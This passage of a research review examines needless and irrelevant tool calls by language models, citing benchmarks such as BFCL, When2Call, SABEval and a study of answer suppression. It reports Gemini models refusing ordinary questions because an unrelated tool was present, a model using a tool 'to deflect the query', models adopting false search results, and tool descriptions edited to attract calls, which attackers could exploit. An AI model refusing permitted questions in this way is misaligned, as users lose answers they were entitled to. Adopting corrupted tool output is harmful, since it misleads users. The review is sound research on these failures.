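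Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. They took questions that a model got right, stopped its searching at each earlier point, and made it answer with what it had. Six models averaged 0.62 searches on these questions when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70.5% more than necessary, or about one extra search for every four questions. This may be an overestimate, because a model sometimes guesses correctly after being stopped early, which makes its later searches look unnecessary.

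The quality of the search tool mattered more than most differences between models. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, average TPC rose 3.6-fold, while answer accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. They infer that models search again when the results are poor. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), most agents kept searching even after judging five results in a row to be useless.

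### When a needless search does harm

If a model ignored bad results, a redundant search would only waste money. In *The Web Tool Trap*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested both whether models search redundantly and whether they ignore bad results. Their benchmark, BrowseBench, has 1,500 queries split evenly among culture and society, science and technology, biology and medicine, environment, and finance. They describe three ways browsing agents fail.

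Guo and colleagues call searching for what the model already knows "excessive conservatism". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of unnecessary searches, 24.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B the highest, 52.9%, with GPT-4o at 32.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29.3%. They observed that wording could set off a search. Words that refer to time led models to look up facts that never change, and expressions of doubt had a similar effect.

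Those searches are dangerous because models trust the results too much. When a search returned false information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted it 28.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67.7% of the time. The ten models rank in nearly the same order on both measures, so those that searched needlessly most often also tended to adopt false information most often.

The remaining failure is poor planning, in which an agent puts a complicated request into one search or runs several overlapping ones. Guo and colleagues measured it as the difference between the number of steps the agent took and the number an expert took. The difference ranged from 2.4 to 4.7 steps, but the measure counts extra steps and missing steps alike, so it can't show how much of the difference was excess.

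Newer work confirms that trusting tools too much is risky, because an unnecessary call can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from a web search, a second model and a code executor. On average, the models adopted the corrupted web results 68.0% of the time, and the corrupted results often replaced answers that the models had got right without tools.

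### Long tasks and deployed agents

A chatbot can make needless tool calls from the first message of a conversation. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil-language model. In a preview, one version of the model called a tool on 176 of the 209 opening messages that needed none. One of these calls was a Wikipedia search for "hi".

Most deployed agents, though, work on tasks that do need tools, and the problem is that they make more calls than necessary. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a comparison in which the data company Funnel randomly assigned each new task for its internal data agent to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task and Opus 11. Each model call took 7.8 seconds for GLM and 18.1 for Opus, but GLM took 14% longer to finish a task.

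GLM repeated a database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more rows from a tool that displayed only the first 20. Every call succeeded, so no error message interrupted the loop.

Because tasks were randomly assigned, the difference probably came from the model rather than the mix of tasks. But the account doesn't give the number of tasks or the share that each model completed correctly, and a few loops can distort an average. In a sample of 100 tasks, those two runs would add almost four calls to GLM's mean. Armincat also puts much of the blame on the harness. Some saved instructions referred to tables that didn't exist, and nothing stopped an agent from repeating itself. Opus coped with most of these defects, so the experiment compares how well the two models tolerate a flawed harness as much as how restrained they are.

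Exact repeats are the easiest unnecessary calls to identify in a log. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, counts a database call as repeated if the tool, the arguments and the returned content all match an earlier call. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 16.4 such calls per run, while the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 23.7 despite making fewer calls in total.

Some tool calls beyond the shortest solution help the agent complete the task. With no limit on calls, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 43.3% of the BizAgentBench tasks. It completed 26.7% when limited to twice the number of calls in the reference solution, and 6.7% when limited to one and a half times that number. The agent opened 20.1 documents per task, compared with 5.4 in the reference solutions, partly because several products had similar names and it had to open some of the wrong documents to find the right ones.

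Total call counts are even less informative for harder work. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into the proof language Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol made about 150 calls per run to its three main tools, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 300. *AutoformBench* warns against reading this gap as a difference in efficiency, because Gemini's runs were longer.

For coding agents, *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* comes closer to measuring only the unnecessary calls. A judge model read 2,801 reasoning traces and found that 43% contained verification of something the agent had already settled. The 213 worst runs made a median of 15 tool calls, against 6 in clean runs, and cost 18 times as much without succeeding more often. Some of the prompts demanded unusual certainty, so the 43% isn't the rate under ordinary prompts. That wording added a median of 1.75 calls after the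 agent had already succeeded, and in the most extreme case an agent reran a passing test suite six times.

### How far the rate depends on the model

On simple questions with clear instructions, how often a model calls a tool unnecessarily can depend almost entirely on which model it is. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models the same prompts and nine tools in each of five fields, including finance, medicine and law. Of the 1,000 tasks, 250 were questions that the models should answer directly, such as how dollar-cost averaging works. Seventeen models called a tool on at most 1.61% of these questions, and twelve of those models never did. The other two, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, called one on 77.7% and 98.4%.

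Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 76% of the tasks that needed one and 78% of those that didn't, so its calls had practically no relation to need. Its accuracy, averaged across the two groups, was 49%, about what random guessing would get, compared with 94% for Grok-4.3. Size doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-72B is about as large and made no unnecessary calls.

Soni's prompts made it easy to avoid unnecessary calls, though. The finance prompt lists the kinds of question that need no tool, such as "Explain X", and includes a warning that calling one for them "wastes the user's time". The low rates show that most models can follow such guidance, but not whether they would avoid unnecessary calls without it.

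Training can greatly change how often the same base model uses tools unnecessarily. In *SAAS* (2026), several search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions that required no search. They searched on 45.9% to 100% of those questions, depending on the training method.

How often a model uses a tool also depends on the task. *Diagram-MMU* (2026) offered models a tool for looking up documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 used it on more than 93% of questions that asked for a diagram's code, where documentation is useful, but on only 2.7% of ordinary questions about a diagram. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it on only 15% of one set of coding questions, but when it did, it often searched repeatedly without using the results. It gave complete responses to fewer coding questions when the tool was available, a drop of about 24 percentage points.

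Even trivial changes to the context can affect how often a model makes an unnecessary tool call. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) asked a DeepSeek Flash model to open a simulated door. The prompt said which key worked and that an optional inspection would only repeat this information. The model still inspected the key in 14 of 48 sessions, but in none of 48 when a short exchange about penguins being birds came before the request. The door opened every time in both conditions. In a later version with four doors, the model made no inspections even without the penguin exchange, so the rate of 14 in 48 reflects the particular prompt as much as the model.

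The harness has a comparable influence. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* compared two harnesses with the same models, tasks and prompts. Claude Code took two to seven times as many turns as PI.DEV, with similar success. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% under PI.DEV.

Evidence on the newest models is sparse, and some of it is incidental. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports an experiment in which some harnesses left built-in tools available. Gemini 3.8 Flash used a tool in 46 of 400 runs, and 42 of those runs ended without an answer, although the records don't show whether tool use was the cause. Gemini 4 Argon used no tools in 86 runs, and neither did four GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models in OpenAI's Codex harness. The absence of tool calls is encouraging for the newest models, but the experiment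 wasn't designed to elicit them.

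## Irrelevant tools, and the features of a tool that prompt a call

Unlike the arithmetic and search tests, tests of irrelevant calls give models only tools that can't do the task. Error rates in these tests range from almost zero to 90%, and much of the difference comes from how the tool appears to the model, especially what inputs it takes.

### Tests with no suitable tool

The standard test is part of a larger benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its irrelevance items pair a request with functions that can't serve it. In one item, reprinted in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), the user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 meters and a height of 5 meters, but the only function available calculates body mass index from weight and height. A model passes if it makes no call, whether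 it works out the area itself or explains that the function doesn't apply. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 240 items of this kind in the benchmark's main set and 884 in its "live" set, which draws on requests from users.

When Zeng and colleagues ran the irrelevance test, leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, passed 80.2% of the time on average and open-weight models 62.5%. The test doesn't measure gaps in a model's reasoning, so it can't confirm their view that irrelevant calls make up for those gaps. Any of these models can multiply 10 by 5 and halve the result, so a call on the triangle item would have some other cause.

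*MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) labels queries by whether they need a tool, and also tests whether a model picks the right one. According to *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), the tool-selection test has 4,287 cases and 199 tools. In one of its four subtasks, no suitable tool is available, and the model should say so instead of naming one.

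Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, criticize BFCL for using tools that are often largely unrelated to the request, which makes them easy to reject. They had a language model read each tool's definition and write a related question that the tool couldn't answer. In one example, the model needs to look up grades but is offered a database of student records. They also score what the model does instead of calling a tool. The model has to choose between calling a tool, asking the user a question, admitting that it can't answer, and answering directly. A direct answer is always invented, because every question needs live data, a database or a special tool.

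The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4-Turbo passed only 35.6% of BFCL's irrelevance items, compared with 83.8% for GPT-4o, but scored slightly higher on When2Call (64.3% to 61.3%). Of the eight public open-weight models that Ross and colleagues tested, xLAM-7B had the highest score on BFCL irrelevance (79.8%) and the lowest accuracy on When2Call (42.7%). A low When2Call score doesn't necessarily mean that a model calls tools too often. Only the Llama models called tools regardless of the situation. The Qwen and xLAM models often correctly avoided calling a tool, but then invented an answer or asked for more information when they should have said that they couldn't help.

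Some of When2Call's questions come with no tools. On these, Llama 3.1 8B rated a tool call as the best of the four replies 67% of the time, and the Qwen 2.5 models did so 21% to 23% of the time. Ross and colleagues wrote the calls and offered them as options, so the models might not have produced them unprompted. But the prompt still used each model's usual tool-calling format, which suggests that some wrong calls come from setting a model up as a tool user, not from any feature of a particular tool.

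### When the details of a request fit the wrong tool

Suppose a user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only tool checks for sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool can't answer the question, but its two parameters are a game title and a region, and the request contains exactly one of each.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, found that models are more likely to call a useless tool when every detail in the request can fill one of the tool's parameters and every parameter gets a value. They call this fit structural alignment and the resulting tendency structural alignment bias.

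To measure it, Liu and colleagues needed tools whose parameters could be filled from a request but whose purpose didn't match it. They took existing tools and replaced the specific subject with a blank, so that a tool for checking Nintendo games became a template for checking games on any platform. They filled in each blank in different ways to produce sibling tools with the same parameters but incompatible purposes. They then had GPT-4o write requests for each sibling and paired each request with a different one. The resulting dataset, SABEval, has 101 templates and 5,050 cases. No case has a usable tool, so every call is an error.

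They tested five small open-weight models, with reasoning mode switched off in those that had one. They counted a case as a call if the most probable start of the model's output was the marker that opens a tool call. For comparison, they also paired each request with a tool drawn at random. In another version, they added four parameters to every template and the matching details to every request.

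| Model | Calls to a random tool | Calls to a sibling tool | Calls to a sibling tool with four more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

Something other than the parameters could explain the gap between the random tools and the siblings. A Nintendo tool is much closer in subject to a PlayStation question than a random tool is, and the model might have confused the two platforms. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the request and the tool's purpose fixed and edited a single parameter, using the version of SABEval with one extra parameter per template. Qwen3-8B called the unedited tools in 53.4% of cases.

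Replacing one parameter with something the request didn't mention, such as whether to include downloadable extras, cut this to 23.2%. In Watt-Tool-8B, the same edit removed 83% of the wrong calls. The edit also left the model without a value it needed for the call, which could be why it held back. Removing a parameter avoids this problem, because the model can still fill in everything the tool asks for and only a detail of the request is left over. Removing one cut Qwen3-8B's calls to 26.1%. Adding a parameter for which the request gave no value only cut them to 46.2%, so a leftover detail reduced this model's calls more than a missing value did.

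The edits also show that fit isn't the whole explanation. After a substitution, Qwen3-8B still called the wrong tool in 23.2% of cases, hundreds of times its rate for random tools. The remaining parameters still fitted and the subject was still close, so the experiment can't separate the two influences.

Similar wording is a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues moved details from the tool's parameters into its description. In one case, the user wants hiking shoes for men who overpronate, and the tool recommends sandals by foot condition and gender. The edited tool recommends "male sandals" and has only foot condition as a parameter. Edits like this made the tool's text more similar to the request by a standard measure, but the models called the tools less often. With four details moved, Qwen3-8B's call rate fell from 83.1% to 57.1%.

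Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-32B called the unedited tools in 62.2% of cases, more than any of the three smaller Qwen3 models. Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-14B's wrong calls on a smaller sample, but only from 50.8% to 29.2%. Liu and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Two competing pathways

Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Language models pass information between parts of a text through attention heads, and an attention weight sets how much a head carries from one position to another. For each weight, they estimated how the balance between calling and refusing would shift if that weight were zero. They measured the balance as

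$$\log P(\text{start of a call}) - \log P(\text{likeliest start of a refusal})$$

Many weights affect this balance for reasons unrelated to whether the tool is suitable. To exclude them, the researchers compared pairs of cases in which a single edit reversed the model's decision. In some pairs, the model wrongly called the tool, then stopped calling it after an edit made one parameter no longer fit. The weights that mattered much more before that edit than after it form what the researchers call the structural pathway, which promotes calls. In other pairs, the model rightly refused the tool, then made the call when the right tool replaced it. The researchers used these pairs to identify a semantic pathway, which suppresses calls to tools with the wrong purpose. In Qwen3-8B, each pathway consisted of the 23 highest-ranked weights.

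When the model made a wrong call, the structural pathway was stronger and the semantic pathway weaker than when it refused. The structural pathway also grew stronger as the number of fitting parameters rose. In the Qwen3 models, much of this pathway's attention went to the instructions on how to format a call. The two fine-tuned Llama models, ToolACE and Watt-Tool, did not show this pattern.

This correlation could be a by-product of the decision, so Liu and colleagues changed the weights directly. They strengthened the semantic pathway by 10% to 50% and weakened the structural one by a similar amount, choosing the exact settings for each model. On tools from templates they hadn't used to find the pathways, the average rate of wrong calls across all models and versions of SABEval fell by about 80%, from 56.3% to 10.7%. The result was weakest for Qwen3-4B with four extra parameters, where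 the rate fell from 89.8% to 36.0%.

The method did little harm to ordinary tool use. No score on ACEBench, which tests this, moved by more than four percentage points, although accuracy on single calls fell slightly in four of the five models. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers who rent a closed model don't have.

Prompting did much less. Adding the sentence "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" reduced wrong calls by 11 percentage points on average, and by almost nothing in ToolACE and Watt-Tool. Showing Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal raised its rate of wrong calls from 30.4% to 63.7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that another full tool definition in the context strengthened the bias. A one-sentence description of a correct refusal, without a tool definition, left the rate at 30.5%.

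### What random pairing fails to test

A model could pass a test built from random pairs without considering what a tool is for. If its only rule were to call a tool whenever the details of the request fit the tool's parameters, it would score nearly 100%, because random tools almost never fit. The same model would score zero on SABEval, where the parameters always fit. An error rate of 0.16% on random pairs is therefore very weak evidence that a model can recognize an irrelevant tool.

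Liu and colleagues say that earlier tests, including BFCL and MetaTool, typically pair requests with randomly drawn tools. This seems too harsh on BFCL. The triangle request gives a height, which is also a parameter of the body mass index function, so the tool partly fits the request. Models also fail BFCL's irrelevance items far more often than they call random tools in Liu and colleagues' experiment, although the two sets of results come from different models. When2Call comes closer to a fair test because its questions stay within the tool's subject, but it doesn't control how well they fit the tool's parameters.

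Some training data has the same weakness. *APIGen* (2024) describes examples meant to teach a model when not to call. One pairs a question about the weather in Palo Alto on a certain date with a tool that returns house prices for a city. Another offers a weather tool that takes a city but no date. In both examples the tool has no parameter for the date, so a model could learn to refuse from that mismatch alone. Liu and colleagues didn't establish whether the bias comes from general training or from training in tool use.

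In practice, an agent is also likely to have tools that closely resemble each other. An agent that works for one company may have separate tools for orders, refunds and transfers, all of which take an account and an amount. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a refund when the agent can only transfer funds. If the agent calls the transfer tool because the account and amount fit, it could send the money to the wrong place.

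### Order and earlier conversation

The order in which tools are listed can affect whether a model calls one, regardless of whether the tool fits the request. In another door experiment with DeepSeek Flash, Yin made two keys work and ran each of twelve layouts twice, changing only whether the door-opening tool or the redundant inspection tool was listed first. The model inspected a key in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool came first and in 1 of 12 when it came second. The door opened in all 24 sessions.

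In nine of the twelve layouts, the model made an inspection only when that tool came first. In one it did so only when the tool came second, and in two it made none in either order. If order made no difference and the layouts were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. But Yin had not planned this comparison as the main test. Yin had predicted that the model would make no inspections, and it made ten.

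The drop in inspections after the penguin exchange also came from a secondary test, a planned replication of an earlier, smaller result. Compared with sessions that had no prior exchange, inspections fell from 8 to none in one batch and from 6 to none in the other. Yin's main prediction was about a long exchange about penguins compared with a short one, and there were no inspections after either. In three of the 14 sessions with an inspection, the model named the working key in its reply before inspecting it.

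The order of the tools didn't matter when nothing else favoured an inspection. With the door already open, the model walked through at once in all 24 sessions, including the 12 in which the inspection tool came first. In another version, the model had to choose a key, carry it and open the door. It proposed inspecting both keys in 12 of the 24 sessions with the inspection tool first and in none of the 24 with the opening tool first. This time the requests did harm, because the harness allowed only one call per reply. It rejected the double request and ended the session before the door opened.

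These results all come from one model, with Chinese prompts and small samples, and several of Yin's advance predictions failed. The experiments are good evidence that irrelevant features can change whether a model makes a needless check, but they don't show how often this happens elsewhere. When asked afterwards to explain its first step, the model gave caution as the reason if it had inspected and the stated facts if it hadn't. None of its eight explanations mentioned the order of the tools, so asking a model why it made a call may not reveal this kind of influence.

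### Names, descriptions and parameters

A larger experiment with newer models provides stronger evidence on tool order. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus sets of tools that could all serve the request. The tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order and doing two jobs on GitHub. In each comparison, the tools differed in only one respect: server name, tool name, description or parameters.

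When two order-placing tools differed only in their names, all five models picked whichever came first in 92% to 100% of trials. To separate this pull from the effect of the wording, Li and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of choosing tool *i* is

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}$$

Here *x* is 1 if the tool has the more common or fuller wording and 0 if it doesn't, β is the effect of that wording, and γ is the effect of the tool's position. If position is equal and β = 0, the model is equally likely to choose either of two tools. Among the effects distinguishable from zero, the median size was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. At those medians, the model would choose the tool with the favoured wording about 98% of the time in a parameter comparison and 81% in a server-name comparison.

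Some parameter edits look trivial to a person. The models chose an email tool in only 1% to 10% of trials when its recipient field was called "recipient_id" instead of "to", but in 35% to 51% when it was called "receiver". Li and colleagues infer that "recipient_id" suggests an account number, while the request supplies an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field, which supports this explanation. Such differences are common in practice. In a collection of 367,174 published tools, 169 email tools named "send_email" had 78 different sets of parameters.

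The form of the request also affected which tool the models chose. All five models preferred a GitHub tool with separate fields for a project's owner and name when the user gave the two separately. When the user combined them in a single path, the preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus favoured the tool with a single field. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that models respond to the match between a request's details and a tool's parameters, but here the match helped the models choose among tools that worked.

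A fuller description also attracted calls. In 21 of 30 comparisons, the models clearly favoured a description that explained the parameters or the results over one that only stated the tool's function, and they never clearly favoured the shorter one. Li and colleagues also cite Faghih and colleagues (2025), who increased a tool's use more than tenfold by editing its description. Both developers and attackers can exploit this to attract calls to their tools. It is less certain that parameters affect calls more than descriptions do, because the result depends on which edits the researchers compare. For example, renaming the parameter "to" as "recipient_id" is misleading in a way that shortening a description isn't.

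A difference in what the tools could do could outweigh their order. When the user wanted to copy in another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when that tool also had a badly named field, "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and sometimes chose the tool that couldn't do what the user asked.

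Every request in this experiment needed a tool call, and nearly every trial ended in one, so Li and colleagues measured which tool a model picks, not whether it calls one unnecessarily. Their results can explain which tool an agent picks when it makes a needless call, but Yin's small experiments are more direct evidence that order affects whether it makes one.

### One option in several forms

If a model called a tool only for what the tool does, it should choose the same option about equally often in any form. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, a study of models' preferences and possible welfare, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models the option to leave a conversation, which they call bailing. They compared offering it as a tool, as a special phrase the model could output, and as a question inserted after the model's reply.

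When given a way to leave real conversations, three open-weight models did so between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the form of the exit. Ensign and colleagues think the true range is lower, 0.06% to 7%, partly because the conversations contained replies by other models. Changing the form of the exit also tended to change which conversations each model left, whereas rewording the exit within one form mostly changed how often the model left. A more dramatic tool name and description, which presented the exit as ending the chat, raised the rate in some models and lowered it in others.

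The order of the options also mattered. On 59 harmless prompts, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left 59% of the time when the inserted question mentioned leaving first and 11% when it mentioned continuing first. This model was unusually likely to leave, and the direction of the order effect varied between models and even between prompts.

The comparison between forms is less controlled than Yin's or Li and colleagues' comparisons. The inserted question asks for a decision after every reply and mentions feeling disrespected or upset, while the tool is in the system prompt and does neither. Some exits were also misunderstandings. For example, if the user had been asking the model to rephrase sentences, it might rephrase the inserted question too. Errors like this accounted for 22% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exits on one set of conversations.

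Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also sometimes called the exit tool 5 to 15 times in a row before doing what the user had asked, even though the tool's description said that calling it would not affect the current conversation. Qwen3-8B handled the same description correctly.

Ensign and colleagues then tried to control for the presence of any tool in the prompt by adding a useless one that returned a random word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began calling it instead of refusing, and in one case its stated reason was that it could use the tool "to deflect the query". The tool was irrelevant to every request but still changed the model's responses, so it couldn't serve as a neutral control.

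## What changes when a tool is present but not used

A tool can change a model's answers even if the model never calls it. The best evidence comes from Paturi and colleagues, who asked six models the same easy questions with and without a related tool that the questions didn't require. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Four of the models account for almost all of this drop, and it is clear only for the three Gemini models that much of the drop happened when they didn't call the tool.

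### The same question in three conditions

The test covers ten subjects, each with one tool and 50 pairs of questions. Only one question in each pair needs the tool. The mathematics tool evaluates definite integrals, so one question asks for the integral of *x*² from 0 to 2, and its pair asks for the indefinite integral. The weather tool reports current conditions, and one question that doesn't need it asks which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

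The researchers tested each model on the questions that don't need the tool. Each model answered them without the tool, with the tool, and with the tool after an earlier exchange in which it had handled the paired question. The researchers kept the wording and settings the same and didn't tell the models to use or avoid the tool.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Correct, tool available after an earlier call | Unneeded calls, tool available |
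|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 39.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 76.0% |
| Average | 98.2% | 63.5% | 69.5% | 24.6% |

Llama raises the average rate of unneeded calls to 24.6%, from 14.3% for the other five models. A model's call rate also poorly predicts how much accuracy it lost. Grok called the tool in 16.0% of runs and got every question right, while Flash-Lite called it half as often and lost 76 percentage points of accuracy.

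Each condition used the same questions, so we can count the answers that changed. Of the 2,945 answers that were correct without a tool, 1,056 became wrong when the tool was available, while 16 of the 55 wrong answers became right. If the models had repeated the test without a tool, they would have given about 55 wrong answers again, so chance can't explain 1,056 losses. It could explain the changes in GPT-OSS, which lost 14 correct answers and gained 8.

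The totals also give a minimum for how many of these losses happened without a call. Flash-Lite lost 380 answers but called the tool in only 39 runs, so it lost at least 341 answers without calling it. The same calculation gives at least 105 of 202 lost answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41 of 171 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama the minimum is zero, because it made 380 calls and lost 289 answers. Across all six models, at least 489 of the 1,056 losses (46%) happened without a call, all but two of them in Gemini models.

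Answer suppression occurs when a model answers a question correctly without a tool but fails to answer it when the tool is present. Flash-Lite failed to answer three-quarters of the questions, yet it would pass a test for unneeded calls 92.2% of the time.

### A tool's scope as a limit on the model

Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. For example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool. When it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

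Developers had reported similar refusals from older Gemini models. In the forum thread *Google Gemini not provides response if tools are given*, Gemini 1.0 Pro named the US president when it had no tools, but after the developer added a function that multiplies two numbers, it replied that the available tools "lack the desired functionality". A developer in *Functions and their usage* got the same kind of refusal to the question "Who is James T. Kirk", and a reply in the thread called it "a known issue" that models always try to use a tool.

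William_Blackburn reports the same problem with Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Need help understanding function calling mixed with prompts answered without functions*. With only a salary calculator available, the model refused to define the word "entangle", then defined it when told to ignore the tools. In another session, it refused to describe San Francisco but explained machine learning after making one salary calculation.

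These reports are anecdotal, and one person tried and failed to reproduce William_Blackburn's problem. But they agree with the experiment, and they suggest that even an unrelated tool can trigger a refusal, such as a multiplication tool when the question is about presidents. GPT-OSS and Grok hardly changed in the experiment, which, together with these reports, suggests that the cause lies in how Google trained or served its models.

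The results by subject support the explanation less clearly. With the tool available, the median share of correct answers across the six models was lowest for indefinite integration (37%) and geography (38%), and highest for measurement (91%) and civics (90%). According to Paturi and colleagues, models lost the most accuracy where the tool's function was closest to the question. That fits integration but not measurement, where the tool converts units. One sample measurement question asks how many metres are in a kilometre. The tool can answer that, so the question shouldn't have been grouped with those the tool couldn't help with.

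Llama probably failed for a different reason. It called the tool on every question that needed it but answered only 35.0% of them correctly, so it had trouble producing a correct answer even after an appropriate call. Its prompt format may also have encouraged calls. The sample tool prompt in Meta's *Llama 3.1* guide tells the model to "respond with a JSON for a function call". In *Improve chat template for function calling*, a user complains that the standard template, which contains this wording, makes Llama models call a function nearly every time one is available. If the test software used that template, the prompt told Llama to call the tool even though the researchers hadn't written that instruction.

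*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines how the list of available tools affects the internal state of three small models, Qwen 3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment kept each request the same but deleted the tool it required from a list of 15. In 35 cases, the model named another tool. Its state in a late layer, just before it replied, predicted which tool it would name in 22 of those cases, while the state recorded before the deletion predicted it in 7. The tool list therefore affects the model's state before it produces any output, although this experiment concerned the choice between tools, not refusals.

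### An instruction that restores most answers

If models misunderstand what a tool's presence means, explaining it to them should help. Paturi and colleagues repeated the whole test with an added instruction that tools are optional, that having them doesn't limit what the model may answer, and that it should use one only when the question requires it. If the tool doesn't suit the question, the model is told to answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing.

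| Model | Correct, tool not needed | Correct, tool needed | Calls, tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 89.8% |
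| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% | 100.0% → 99.6% |

The instruction raised average accuracy on questions that didn't need the tool from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss, though Flash-Lite still failed on more than a third of them. It also made some models skip calls they needed, especially GPT-OSS, whose rate of needed calls fell by 22 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the tool as often as before on questions that needed it, but its accuracy on them fell by 8.6 points. Average accuracy on these questions still rose from 79.7% to 88.2%, because Llama and Flash-Lite improved so much.

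The recovery shows that the models could still produce the answers, but it is weaker evidence that they had misunderstood the tool's scope, because the instruction also tells them to answer instead of refusing, which might work whatever the cause. Llama's improvement on questions that needed the tool must have another explanation, since those questions were within the tool's scope. Paturi and colleagues don't report how often models made unneeded calls under the instruction, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from fewer calls.

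An earlier tool call also helped the two models that had lost the most answers. Llama regained 165 answers and lost 31 others, and Flash-Lite regained 99 and lost 21. Gemini 2.5 Flash regained 64 and lost 81, and Gemini 2.5 Pro regained 74 and lost 86. These last two differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each model saw each question only once per condition.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged every answer, without an answer key. This probably matters little, because the questions were easy and any bias towards Gemini models would have made their losses look smaller. A bigger limitation is that each request offered only one tool, while many agents have dozens. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

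The exact rates may also depend on how the tool description and prompt are worded. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45% of runs on graph problems under one description of the tool and 92% under another. Qwen2.5-72B's call rate on graph problems differed by 99 percentage points between prompt wordings. That difference disappeared when every prompt ended with the same sentence instead of its own output-format instruction.

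### The tool-use tax

Tools can lower accuracy through answer suppression. Zhang and colleagues describe another way, the "tool-use tax", in which a model can lose more correct answers through the process of calling a tool than it gains from the tool's results. They measured this by adding the parts of tool use one at a time, as in the earlier equation. The table gives accuracy on 500 GSM8K math problems, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences added.

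| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, step-by-step reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-calling format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calculator that returns a placeholder | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the three steps are

$$\underbrace{-4.0}_{\text{format}} \; \underbrace{-\,37.9}_{\text{protocol}} \; \underbrace{+\,27.8}_{\text{execution}} = -14.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

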